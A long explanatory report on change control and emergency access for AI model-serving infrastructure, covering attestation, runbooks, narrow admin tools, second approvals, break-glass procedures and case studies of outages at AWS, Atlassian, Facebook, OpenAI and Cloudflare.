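The flyingpenguin post goes too far in treating these findings as evidence against Apple's extension to Google Cloud on the grounds that both use "the same stack". Both systems use NVIDIA GPUs, but WhatsApp's has AMD processors and Apple's has Intel ones, and different engineers wrote the software. The audit does show that a company with plenty of money and expertise can get attestation wrong in several ways, which is a good reason to want a review before launch. Such reviews also have gaps. NCC Group's (2025) review of Private AI Compute, Google's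 counterpart to Apple's service, noted limits in its coverage of several components, including part of the attestation.

### Debugging without a login

Engineers lose a lot of convenience when they can't log in to servers. Suppose v213 crashes at random about three times a day across a company's 400 servers. On an ordinary server, an engineer would log in after a crash and investigate. Without remote login, the server only reports that it crashed. To learn more, engineers have to write a new metric, get it through review, then build and release v214.

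Even then, the canaries won't help much, because four servers out of 400 would together have one crash every 33 days on average. To catch one within a day, the company has to put the diagnostic version on most of its servers. Engineers can also run the image on a test machine with a debugger attached, but a rare crash may depend on real traffic that they can't reproduce there.

Replacing a server can also destroy evidence. If automation wipes a misbehaving server within minutes, investigators can't find out whether a bug or an intruder was responsible. The company could take the server out of service and save a copy of its memory before wiping it. That copy would contain users' conversations and the model's weights, so it would need as much protection as the server did.

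### Reloading large weights

A web server can restart from a new image in a minute or so, but a model server also has to load its weights, which is why the model rollback in the previous section would take two and a half hours. If the company's storage can send 40 gigabytes a second in total, copying a 600-gigabyte file to all 400 servers takes 100 of those 150 minutes, however the company divides the servers into batches.

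The company can avoid most of this by keeping the weights on a separate verified disk in each server. When a server starts with a new software image, it uses the same weights disk and only has to read the weights into GPU memory, which takes one minute at 10 gigabytes a second. A new model still requires the full copy. The company could also start the new servers before stopping the old ones, so that users don't notice, but it would have to pay for spare GPUs.

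### Settings that can still change

Because replacement is slow, operators rarely put everything in the image. If they did, correcting a typo in the system prompt could mean restarting 400 servers. The invented company might reasonably let running servers fetch the prompt, the filter threshold and the routing table from an outside source. But an attacker who controls that source can then set the threshold to 0.99, and every server will still pass attestation because the measured software hasn't changed.

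Apple's servers have settings that can change at run time. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, Apple's current security guide has a chapter on these settings and an appendix on the programs that read them.

An attacker can compromise a server without introducing new code. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that Drinor Selmanaj found a way to write files with full administrator rights and to redirect the system's telemetry, the measurements that servers send out. Apple fixed the flaw in 2026. A list of permitted code doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because an approved program can still run after the files it reads have been altered.

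MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), which appears to be the official entry for the same flaw, describes it more vaguely, as a fault in handling file paths that could let an attacker in a privileged network position leak sensitive information. It rates the flaw as medium, with no effect on integrity, which is hard to reconcile with the file writes Amir describes. The reward equals the maximum Apple announced in 2024 for reaching users' data, or other sensitive information about them, from a privileged network position.

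The invented company can limit the risk by having servers accept only signed settings, so a stolen storage password isn't enough to change their settings. It can also build the threshold's permitted range into the image, so that raising the threshold to 0.99 requires a new image, with all the reviews and tests that involves. It can include the hash of the current settings in each attestation so that the key service can detect when they differ from the approved ones.

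### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on secrets stored in chips, and researchers keep finding ways to extract them. In the first four months of 2026, Google Cloud's *Release notes* recorded a vulnerability in Intel's confidential computing firmware and another affecting AMD's version. Trail of Bits has also disclosed flaws in how several confidential computing systems encrypt their disks. According to Trail of Bits' *trusted execution environment*, the flaws let someone with access to the disks read and change confidential data.

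Physical attacks are harder to fix with an update. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory to extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an altered machine look correct, and the same weakness can undermine the attestation of GPUs attached to it.

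Apple assumes that some physical attacks will succeed. It takes high-resolution images of each of its own servers' components before sealing the case, and checks the servers again when they reach the data centre. It also spreads requests over many servers, which limits how many an attacker could see by capturing one machine. Spreading requests does less to protect model weights, because each server holds all or a large part of the model, and capturing a single machine may be enough to steal it.

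These attacks matter less for the two aims of change control because they require physical access to the memory chips, which isn't involved when an engineer mistypes a command or a remote thief uses a stolen password. A technician in the data centre could carry out such an attack, though, so a company that has removed every remote login still has to control who can touch the machines.

### The power to sign an image

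When nobody can edit a running server, whoever signs the image controls what every server runs. Each server will pass attestation even if the signed image is malicious, because attestation confirms only that the server is running that image.

Apple could sign a Private Cloud Compute image that records users' requests, and it also writes the phone software that is supposed to check the image. The public log is the main restraint, because devices only trust images listed there, and Apple can't remove an entry without others noticing. But Apple only promises to publish a listed image within 90 days, so a bad image could handle requests for up to three months before outside researchers can examine it. They would probably find it eventually. That risk is a strong deterrent for a company that markets itself on privacy, but a weaker one for an insider who needs the image to run for only a week.

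AWS's post describes no public log for Mantle, so customers would have to trust AWS's internal reviews to catch a bad image. The invented company likewise has to trust its own staff. It can extend the separation of roles in its pipeline to the key service by having a different team decide which images may receive the key. A dishonest signer could then still produce a valid image, but servers started from it couldn't decrypt the weights.

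## Routine operations through runbooks, narrow tools and second approvals

Engineers who can't log in to servers still have to deal with faults every day. Suppose the invented company manages its 400 servers in 20 groups of 20, and group 7 starts answering slowly because of a driver fault that a restart clears. Restarting the group immediately would cut off users in the middle of an answer, so engineers drain it first by sending it no new requests and letting it finish the ones it has.

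### From written steps to a narrow tool

The company might begin with a runbook, a written procedure for this fault:

1. Confirm from the monitoring data that group 7 is the slow one.
2. Check that at least 340 servers, the number the service needs at peak, will stay in use.
3. Tell the load balancer to send group 7 no new requests.
4. Wait until the group has finished its current requests.
5. Restart the servers, four at a time.
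6. Check each server's attestation and send it test questions.
7. Return traffic to the group.

An engineer working at three in the morning may type 17 instead of 7 or skip step 4. A program that performs the steps in order and stops when a check fails prevents most of these mistakes. But if the program runs with the engineer's own permissions, the engineer's account still needs control-plane permissions broad enough to stop all 400 servers. The engineer, or a thief with the engineer's password, can bypass the program and use those permissions directly.

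The company can fix this by running the program as a small service with its own identity. That identity can drain, restart and return a group of servers, and do nothing else. Engineers' accounts lose those rights and can only send the service a request:

```
restart_group  group=7  reason=INC-2291
```

The tool rejects the request to restart group 7 if the group is healthy, if the restart would leave fewer than 340 servers in use, or if there is no open fault report numbered INC-2291. Someone who steals access to the tool can therefore do no more than restart a group that was already slow.

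Google made a similar change years ago. Its engineers used to set up new clusters with scripts that logged in to machines over SSH, and most of the commands needed full administrator rights. According to Google's first book on site reliability engineering, worries about advanced attackers led the company to cut those rights to the minimum. It replaced the logins with "admin servers", small programs that perform specific actions, such as installing a package or draining a service, and log each request's sender, parameters and result. Someone with permission to install packages could no longer read the logs on the same machine.

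Even a tool that performs only one task needs limits on how much of that task a user can do. On 28 February 2017 an authorised AWS engineer followed an established playbook to remove a few servers from the S3 storage service, but mistyped one input and removed many more. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), two subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 in the affected region took more than four hours to return to normal. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

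### How to test a runbook

Engineers usually test a runbook first in staging, a copy of the production system without real users. Testing there catches broken commands but can miss wrong inputs, as happened at the software company Atlassian in April 2022.

Atlassian wanted to delete an old app from its customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's identifiers, and the deletion interface accepted both kinds without a warning. Atlassian (2022) describes three checks that missed the mistake. Peer reviewers checked which interface the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. The staging run couldn't catch the mistake because those identifiers didn't exist in staging. A first production run on 30 sites worked because it used correct identifiers from before the misunderstanding. The next run deleted 883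 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes.

Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because a standard workflow had deleted the sites. The company knew how to restore one site but had no runbook for restoring hundreds together, and some customers waited up to 14 days. A tool that accepted only app identifiers would have rejected the list. Atlassian decided to require reversible "soft deletes" across all its systems. By November, according to Atlassian (2022), it had also reduced the number of services that could run deletions.

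Staging is also a good place for fault injection, in which engineers break something on purpose to test how the procedure handles it. For the restart tool, they could make one server hang while it drains, or kill the program after step 3. Killing it there leaves group 7 out of use but not restarted, and the next run should resume with that group. If it starts with another group instead, a few crashes could drain most of the service. In its January 2026 drill, Microsoft ran this kind of test in production with a deliberately faulty configuration.

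A runbook that passes every test can still go out of date. Google once configured a large storage cluster to leave the first of each machine's 12 disks unused. A year later, automation that treated any machine with an unused first disk as empty wiped the cluster's data, though Google had live copies elsewhere.

To find such mismatches, Google wrote Prodtest, a series of automatic tests that check a live service's configuration and stop at the first failure. When another team's misconfiguration caused a delay, engineers could ask for a new test to catch it next time. Google then paired each test with an automatic fix, an approach it later called deeply flawed. Some tests failed at random and some fixes weren't safe to repeat, so a false alarm could trigger a fix that left a service in an inconsistent state. The invented company could more safely run its restart tool every night in a mode that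 checks every name, permission and limit without changing anything.

Who runs the automation also matters. Google once put a single team in charge of other teams' set-up automation. Those systems changed more than a thousand times a day, and the team no longer knew them well, so steps went missing. Google eventually made each service's own team responsible for its set-up automation again.

Authors are poor judges of their own runbooks because they fill the gaps from memory. Step 1 is to look at the monitoring data, but a newcomer may not know which of 30 graphs to open. A colleague who didn't write the runbook should carry it out in staging while the author watches without helping. Repeating this exercise also keeps people in practice. Google's book warns that operators lose their fluency when automation takes over daily work. When AWS had to restart the two S3 subsystems in 2017, it had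 not fully restarted them in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than it expected.

### Runbooks for prompts and models

When engineers revert a system prompt, the old text may not suit the current system. It might tell the assistant to use a search tool that the company has since removed. The runbook should therefore name the exact version to restore and require a few test conversations with the current model. As with a software rollback, engineers also have to revert the reviewed file. They should then compare the full text that reaches the model with the approved text, since other code may add to it, as happened with Grok. The company also has to decide what to do about open conversations, because the model's earlier answers stay in them and can influence later ones even under the corrected prompt.

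In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls that immediately required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the next day that global access had returned. Anthropic had to re-enable Fable 5 separately on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of approved US organisations.

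A runbook for withdrawing a model needs to list every route to it, including partners' clouds. If the runbook allows for withdrawing the model from only some users, engineers should check beforehand that they can tell those users from the rest.

The runbook also has to specify what replaces the model. Reloading older weights on all of the invented company's servers takes two and a half hours, which is too slow for an order with immediate effect. The company could keep the older model running on 40 servers at all times, but these could handle only about a tenth of normal traffic, so the runbook should specify in advance who gets to use them.

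### Google's Zero Touch Production

Zero Touch Production extends this way of working to every change. Each change is made by automation, checked in advance by software or made through audited break-glass access. For group 7, a monitoring program could detect the fault and call the restart tool automatically, or an engineer could call the tool, which would check the request. Engineers would use break-glass access if the tool were broken.

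In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) describe how their team at Google chooses how to modify production resources. Engineers use automation if they can, and otherwise a tool that guides them through the steps. If no tool fits, they ask a colleague to approve one command. They break glass only when an incident needs an immediate change and all of these have failed. The team still rotates one unusual set of credentials by hand, with a colleague's approval, because automating this would save only a couple of hours a year.

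In the system Czapiński and Wolafka describe, automation gets permission to manage only the resources it needs. Critical systems consult a central safety check before making a change. The check can stop someone from shutting down a service that still has user traffic, and it can freeze all changes during an outage.

The central check catches conflicts that individual tools miss. Suppose the restart tool is about to take the 20 servers of group 7 out of use while another program is upgrading 50 others. Each operation stays within the invented company's limit of 60 servers out of use, but together they would reach 70, which only a check that tracks both can prevent.

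Rate limits reduce the damage from mistakes that pass every check. If the company allows four restarts every five minutes, a command that mistakenly targets all 400 servers takes more than eight hours to finish. An engineer who notices after 12 minutes can stop it when only 12 servers have been affected. Barrett and colleagues recommend building the rate limiter separately from the automation it controls, so that one bug is unlikely to break both.

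Google still had many old command-line tools that could stop a service if someone typed the wrong target, and changing each of them would have been expensive. It put a proxy in front of them instead, a program that receives commands and runs them on the engineer's behalf. Google's 2020 book on security and reliability follows a command to stop a job:

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, which logs it.
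2. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to a group that may use this tool.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for someone from a second group to approve it.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the result.

The servers accept administrative commands only from the proxy, except in break-glass situations. The proxy's rules are kept in a file, with tests that check whether a given command would get through. The book's sample rule allows any parameters once a senior colleague approves, so the approver has to notice if the target is wrong.

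Proxies cost money to run. They can also fail, so Google runs several copies. An attacker who captures one gains limited power, because the proxy carries out each command under the caller's identity and has no high privileges of its own.

The proxies are needed even with the signed builds described earlier. Czapiński and Wolafka point out that even if servers run only reviewed software, an engineer acting alone can shut a service down or roll it back to an old version with a known security hole. Under Zero Touch Production, both actions can require a second person's approval.

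By June 2024, most Google staff had no command-line access to production machines, according to Google's description of its controls. Teams that used to run fixed commands from a playbook had narrow tools to do the same work. Teams that couldn't predict which commands they would need sent them through a proxy, where a second person approved the risky ones. A few teams working on low-level infrastructure kept logins for the hardest faults, but needed someone else's approval to log in.

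### Where the 13% estimate comes from

Google based its estimate of about 13% of outages prevented or made less severe on its own postmortems, the written reviews that follow an outage. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, it set criteria for which outages were in scope, applied them to a set of postmortems it considered statistically relevant, and extrapolated the result to the rest.

Google's 2019 talk gives the figure as 13% of "all outages in scope", while its 2020 book gives it as 13% of "all Google-evaluated outages", which may be a larger group. If only half of the evaluated outages were in scope, for example, 13% of those in scope would be 6.5% of all evaluated outages.

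The estimate is also a company's retrospective judgement of its own system. Reviewers who know what caused an outage can easily imagine a check that would have stopped it, but engineers might not have thought of that check beforehand. The estimate counts outages that would have been shorter the same as those that would have been prevented. Neither source mentions subtracting outages that broken proxies or slow approvals might cause or prolong. But the estimate also leaves out misuse that causes no outage, so it may understate the security benefit. The figure is therefore a poor forecast for another company.

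Beekley and Bird report that after one team made its order of methods compulsory at the start of 2022, the number of individually approved commands fell by half compared with the previous year. This result from a single team suggests that engineers can give up a good deal of manual access, but it doesn't show how many outages that prevented.

### Temporary access

Some faults don't fit any tool, so people occasionally need broader rights. With standing access, the invented company's 140 engineers would have those rights for all 168 hours of the week, a total of 23,520 engineer-hours. If the company instead granted them for four hours at a time, about ten times a week, the total would be 40 engineer-hours. Someone who stole a random engineer's password at a random moment would then have about a 0.2% chance of finding the rights active. Otherwise the thief would have to request them, which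 would alert a colleague.

In Google's version, called access on demand, people who may need a role are "eligible" for it but have none of its powers until they give a business reason and another person approves. The grant usually lasts less than a day.

OpenAI used AccessManager to manage access to its research systems in 2024. Each resource had a policy that determined who could approve access and how strict the process was. Requests for storage that held model weights needed approval from more than one person, and access to sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed it. People often request a broad role in such systems because they can't find the narrow one, so OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest suitable roles when an employee searched for a resource. The employee could reject a wrong suggestion, and so could the approvers if the role needed approval.

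Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* had recommended similar rules a year earlier, in July 2023. It argued that nobody should have lasting access to critical production systems, and that people should instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. It recommended this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic described an automated version for access to model weights. An employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission then expires automatically.

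OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 also includes multi-party approval for sensitive actions, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

### Approving one action or a whole role

An approver can consent to one exact action or to a role that allows many. For group 7, the two requests compare like this:

| | One exact action | A role for four hours |
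|---|---|---|
| What the approver sees | "Restart group 7 (20 servers)" | "Operator rights, to fix slow answers" |
| What else the requester can do | Nothing | Anything the role allows, on all 400 servers |
| Whether it works for an unforeseen fault | Only if a suitable command exists | Usually |

Barrett and colleagues prefer approval of exact actions where possible, because the approver can be much surer of what they are authorising. They see broad approval mainly as break-glass access for unusual work. On Beekley and Bird's team, an approved engineer could run the stated command once. They said approval for an urgent command, such as moving traffic away from a faulty region, takes about a minute.

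Exact approval works only if the approver can understand the request. Atlassian's reviewers had an exact list of 883 identifiers but could not see from it that the request would delete whole sites. The approval page should show the request's effect, such as "Delete 883 customer sites". It should also lock the list of targets at approval. If someone moves 30 more servers into group 7 before the command runs, the tool should require a new approval.

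### How a second approval can fail

An approver who gets dozens of harmless requests a day will soon click "approve" without reading. The best remedy is to ask less often. Google lets people run safe commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, without approval. Software can also check the ticket given as the reason for a request, and reject the request before it reaches a person if the ticket is closed or concerns a different group of servers.

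Approvers may also feel unable to refuse. Barrett and colleagues mention requests from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing over the approver's desk. They suggest letting the approver refer the request to a security team afterwards, or having independent reviewers examine all approvals of a certain type or a percentage of them. A junior engineer can then tell a manager that someone else will look at the request. They also advise that before building an approval system, a company should make sure people really can say no.

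Reviewing approvals afterward makes repeated abuse risky, though it can't undo the damage. If reviewers examine a random 10% of approvals, someone who gets ten improper requests approved has about a 65% chance of having at least one examined. A single improper request has only a 10% chance of being examined, so the hypothetical company should review every approval that affects the weights, the prompt or the safety filter.

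Independent review is also one of the few defences against two dishonest engineers approving each other's requests. Such collusion is harder if requesters can't choose their approver. If five of the 140 engineers are dishonest and the system picks an approver at random from the other 139, a dishonest request reaches an accomplice about 3% of the time. The rest go to honest colleagues, who may report them. However, a random approver may know little about the system the request concerns.

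In its May 2025 report, Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its security standard. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Two-party control still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not commit to it being enough to stop them.

Malware can defeat the second approval even if every employee is honest. In most companies the requester and the approver use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can often break into others, then send the request from one machine and approve it from another. The earlier calculation, in which a second approval cut the risk from stolen credentials to 0.9%, assumed that thefts were independent. If there is also a 2% chance that an attacker captures all the workstations together, the total risk is about 2.9%, and requiring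 a third or fourth approval from the same workstations would not reduce that 2%.

Google uses hardened phones to confirm very risky requests to production services. A separate approval service shows the request on the requester's phone, and the action goes ahead only after the requester confirms it there. Giving everyone a second, locked-down computer for production work would also help, but Barrett and colleagues found this expensive and hard to sustain because people end up wanting the same features on both computers. Phones are easier to lock down because people tolerate limits on their apps and network connections.

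Confirmation by phone doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who will confirm the request. Barrett and colleagues recommend also requiring a second person's approval for the riskiest operations. An outside attacker then has to break into two kinds of device, and an insider needs a colleague's consent.

All of this takes time, and an approver has to be available. Czapiński and Wolafka's model of a healthy team has two people on call at once, so one can approve the other's requests. A small company with one person on call at night has to pay for a second or accept more use of emergency access. Even a large company needs a way around the approval service when it fails. At Google, engineers can then contact the team that runs the service, or give a reason and ask to act alone. Czapiński and Wolafka say a request to act alone should probably alert security staff.

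## Break-glass access: how it works and how it fails

Second approvals and temporary roles work only while the systems that grant them are running. If a bad update makes the authorisation system deny every request, nobody can get permission to repair it. For such cases companies keep a break-glass mechanism, which Barrett and colleagues describe as bypassing the authorisation system completely. Cloudflare uses the term more broadly, for procedures that let certain people raise their own privileges in a severe incident. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends ordinary temporary access for most incidents, and break-glass access only when staff can't log in the usual way, for example because the login service is misconfigured or under attack.

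### One use from start to finish

Suppose a certificate expires at three in the morning and the invented company's login service stops working. The 400 servers keep answering users, but no engineer can reach the control plane, and replacing the certificate requires control-plane access. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes a way out of this kind of loop for Kubernetes, and AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* adds advice on who should use such a route and when. At the invented company, it might go like this:

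1. The engineer on call confirms that the main and standby login services are both down, which the company's written rules count as an emergency.
2. The engineer, one of a few people with this right, signs in to an emergency account that doesn't rely on the login service, using a password and a one-time code from a registered device.
3. The engineer requests the emergency role, giving a username and an incident number. The duty manager approves, or a deputy if the manager doesn't answer.
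4. The security team immediately gets an alert.
5. The role opens only the affected systems and expires after an hour.
6. The engineer replaces the certificate and checks that ordinary logins work again.
7. The engineer records the change in the reviewed files, and the company replaces any server that the engineer edited by hand. Colleagues later review what the engineer did.

Two details of AWS's Kubernetes design make this harder to abuse. The engineer must have passed the code check within the past hour, so a thief can't use a session left open the day before. The system also accepts only the engineer's own username, so the log shows who acted even though several people can use the role. The role is created in advance and left unused until it's needed, because creating it during an outage would add a step that could fail.

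AWS usually recommends giving the break-glass role full administrator rights over the affected cluster (a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together), since the fault could be anywhere in it. Access is limited to certain clusters and to a set time. AWS also recommends a separate procedure for each kind of failure, because staff who have one general-purpose emergency route may start using it whenever the pipeline feels slow.

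Restoring someone's permissions doesn't give them a network connection to the broken system. AWS calls this connection the most commonly missed requirement and advises testing it together with the role. It also recommends testing requests that should be refused, such as requests for the role without a code or with an old one. A payment technology company ran AWS's tests in more than 50 accounts before a large migration, and the route passed. The migration locked nobody out, so this case doesn't show how the route performs in an emergency.

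### Accounts in safes, temporary roles, local keys and locked rooms

The emergency role is one of four common designs, and a company can combine them.

| Design | How people get in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed account | They take a hardware key from a safe and sign in to an account with full rights | The account always has its powers, and the log may not show who used it |
| Temporary role | A named person activates a dormant role for an hour or so | It fails if the service that issues the role fails |
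| Local credentials | They use keys they already hold, which servers can check without the login service | The keys may expire during the outage, or last long enough for a thief to use them |
| Restricted location | They connect from a locked room or go to the data centre | Getting there takes time |

Microsoft advises companies that use its login service to keep at least two sealed accounts, with the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places. The accounts should use a different login method from the one administrators normally use. If administrators usually confirm logins with a phone app, for instance, the sealed accounts should use hardware keys. Every sign-in to these accounts should trigger an alert, and staff should test them at least every 90 days.

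Microsoft also says that these accounts should hold full rights permanently. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) calls this kind of arrangement fundamentally flawed and attributes a breach at Microsoft to an account with similar powers. It proposes emergency accounts that can only request temporary rights, which several people must approve. This is safer against theft, but Microsoft warns that nobody can get in if every administrator must activate their role, activation needs approval, and only active administrators can approve. The invented company could require two people without relying on software by keeping the hardware key in one person's safe and giving its PIN to someone else.

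Local credentials can expire before an outage ends, which is why Google calls short-lived ones a "time bomb". Suppose engineers get a new emergency credential every 24 hours and each lasts 24 hours. If a six-hour outage begins at a random moment and stops renewals, the credential has a 25% chance of expiring before the outage ends. Renewing the 24-hour credential every 12 hours would guarantee at least 12 hours of access after renewals stop. To cover longer outages, the company has to accept longer-lived credentials, which are more useful to a thief.

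Google normally gives people no extra trust for being on the company's network. Barrett and colleagues explain that its emergency route does trust connections from "panic rooms", where physical security makes up for the extra trust. The last resort is to visit the servers, as Facebook's engineers did in October 2021. According to Facebook (2021), a maintenance command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected all its data centres from one another, because a bug stopped the audit tool from blocking it. Both the normal network route and the separate emergency one were down, so engineers had to travel to buildings that Facebook had made hard to enter and work on equipment that it had made hard to modify even with physical access.

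### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI's engineers had permission to fix their outage and knew the cause almost immediately, but the system that had to carry out the fix was too busy to respond. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) gives this timeline, in Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December | Engineers test a new monitoring service in staging and see no problem |
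| 2:23 pm, 11 December | They merge the change, which starts the deployment pipeline |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The pipeline applies it to all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Users first notice problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers begin moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The disruption reaches its peak |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
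| 5:45 pm | ChatGPT has largely recovered, as has the programming interface |
| 7:38 pm | All services have recovered |

The new service was supposed to improve reliability by collecting data about the Kubernetes control planes. It made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, the part of the control plane that receives commands, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. Mauskop (2024), an engineer at the hosting company Render, suggests in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* that this was likely because Kubernetes may have to list the programs in the whole cluster and then filter the result to find those on one machine.

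When the number of requests and the work each one takes both grow in proportion to the size of the cluster, the total load grows with the square of that size. A production cluster of 3,000 machines would then put 900 times as much load on its API servers as a staging cluster of 100. OpenAI had checked how much processor time and memory the new service would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

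The damage reached users through DNS, which programs use to look up one another's network addresses. OpenAI's DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine kept a temporary copy of recent addresses, so programs kept working for up to about 20 minutes after the control plane failed. This hid the fault while the rollout continued. Once the copies expired, programs could no longer find one another, and their repeated lookups put more load on the control plane.

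Engineers needed to delete the monitoring service. To do that they had to send a command to the API servers, which were too overloaded to accept it because of the monitoring service. OpenAI tried three ways out of this loop at once:

- It shrank the clusters, so fewer machines sent requests.
- It blocked network access to the administrative interfaces, so no new expensive requests could arrive.
- It gave the API servers more computing power to work through the backlog.

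Together these restored enough control to remove the service. Some clusters took longer to recover because many programs tried to download what they needed at the same time. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after engineers found the cause, and full recovery took four hours and 22 minutes.

OpenAI promised break-glass mechanisms that would let engineers reach the API servers "in any circumstances". The engineers already had permission to access the servers, so extra credentials would not have helped. The emergency route needs its own capacity, such as a reserved share of the API servers' processing time or a way to cut off other requests first. OpenAI also promised to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane, test its systems with deliberately bad changes and monitor cluster health during rollouts.

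Mauskop thinks OpenAI's account of DNS is slightly wrong. DNS servers need the API server when they start, but once running they can answer from memory. In a similar outage in January 2022, Render had restarted the machines that ran its DNS servers, and the DNS servers then couldn't start again. Mauskop suspects that OpenAI's attempt to enlarge its API servers, or the overload itself, caused similar restarts. This is an outsider's guess, but Render's own repair supports the general advice. Render moved DNS off the control-plane machines, and when a monitoring service overwhelmed several of its control planes in May 2024, programs already running stayed up. Separating the two planes also gives engineers more time to get in, because users aren't waiting for them.

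OpenAI had another long outage six months later, on the night of 9 June 2025, when an automatic operating-system update cut many of its GPU servers off from the network. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed. Engineers rebuilt the affected servers from a clean image, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI wrote that recovery took longer because it had no break-glass tooling to restore the servers' network connections. The outage shows that a company needs to plan emergency access for each layer separately, since a route into the control plane is little use for servers that have lost their network. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had broken its December promise, which concerned the API servers.

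### Why the two routes must fail separately

Suppose the invented company's normal access fails 1% of the time and its emergency access 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of the time, or about four hours a year. If everything that breaks normal access also breaks the emergency route, both are down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The emergency route then never works when normal access is down, even though it works 95% of the time overall and passes most tests.

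A small shared part can cause much of this damage. Suppose both routes use the same DNS servers, which fail 0.2% of the time, and each route's overall failure rate stays the same. Both routes would then be down at the same time about 0.24% of the time, nearly five times as often as if they failed independently. Removing the shared part would help more than making the emergency route itself twice as reliable.

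Shared parts are easy to miss because they often lie outside the login system. Engineers may coordinate through a chat service that runs on the broken network, or keep the emergency instructions on a website behind the normal login. Google recommends communicating through a system with as few dependencies as possible. For its own remote access, it puts self-contained copies of critical services on racks in different parts of the world. In a global outage, responders start with the racks they can reach and work outwards.

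### Cloudflare's emergency pathways

Cloudflare protects its own systems with the security products it sells, so an outage of its network can lock out the people who need to repair it. In the global outages of November and December 2025, its security systems kept staff from tools they needed, and some internal systems depended on others that were down. In November, customers without an open session also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel to move their websites elsewhere, because the login page relied on Cloudflare's bot check, which had failed.

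Before these outages, only a handful of people could use Cloudflare's emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had examined which tools engineers need to see, debug and change production, and had built backup authorisation for 18 key services, along with new emergency scripts and proxies. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering department. Cloudflare didn't report how long they took to get in or what went wrong, so outsiders can't judge how well the new routes work.

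Cloudflare wanted more people to have these tools in an outage, whereas Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting them tightly, generally to the team responsible for keeping the service running. Both positions have merit, because adding holders of emergency access makes it more likely that someone is reachable but also that credentials are stolen. Suppose each holder has a 30% chance of being reachable at any given moment and a 0.1% chance of having their credentials stolen in a given period. With five holders, there is a 17% chance that nobody is reachable and a 0.5% chance of a theft. With 20 holders, someone is almost always reachable and the chance of a theft is 2%. With 200 holders, the chance of a theft is 18%, with no useful gain in availability. A rota that always keeps two holders on duty would let the company manage with fewer holders.

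### Skills that fade when automation works

Break-glass access also requires someone who knows what to do once they have it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes it harder for people to have that knowledge. The paper discussed chemical plants and aircraft, where machines handled normal operation and people took over when something went wrong.

The argument is that people lose skills they don't use and find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. They also learn how a system behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Automation takes away this daily practice and leaves people to handle the faults its designers couldn't foresee, which are the hardest. Someone who takes over also lacks a current picture of the system. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to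 30 minutes before their shift to build one up, but an emergency leaves no time for that. The most reliable automated systems may therefore require the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would lack those skills. The invented company may face the same problem once the engineers who used to log in to servers have left.

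Recent work on computer operations partly supports both sides. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system that resolves routine network faults automatically. Far fewer incidents needed human intervention, and the written playbooks preserved knowledge that only senior engineers had held. But *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) notes that engineers who have seen a type of fault before can skip much of the investigation, and that gaps in such knowledge are a leading cause of slow repairs. A playbook also doesn't give new engineers practice with faults that no playbook covers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and cites studies in which people who relied on AI became less skilled or less watchful, though those studies don't measure how engineers perform in outages.

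Drills are the main remedy. Suppose the invented company has a 14-person on-call team, with two people on duty at a time, and two real emergencies a year that require break-glass access. Each person handles one about every three and a half years. A drill every three months gives everyone four attempts a year. Google recommends making drills mandatory, setting a maximum interval between them, and excusing only people who regularly do equivalent work. It also makes the emergency tools resemble the everyday ones. Google's staff normally get remote access through the Chrome browser, so the company added an emergency mode to its Chrome extensions instead of building an unfamiliar program.

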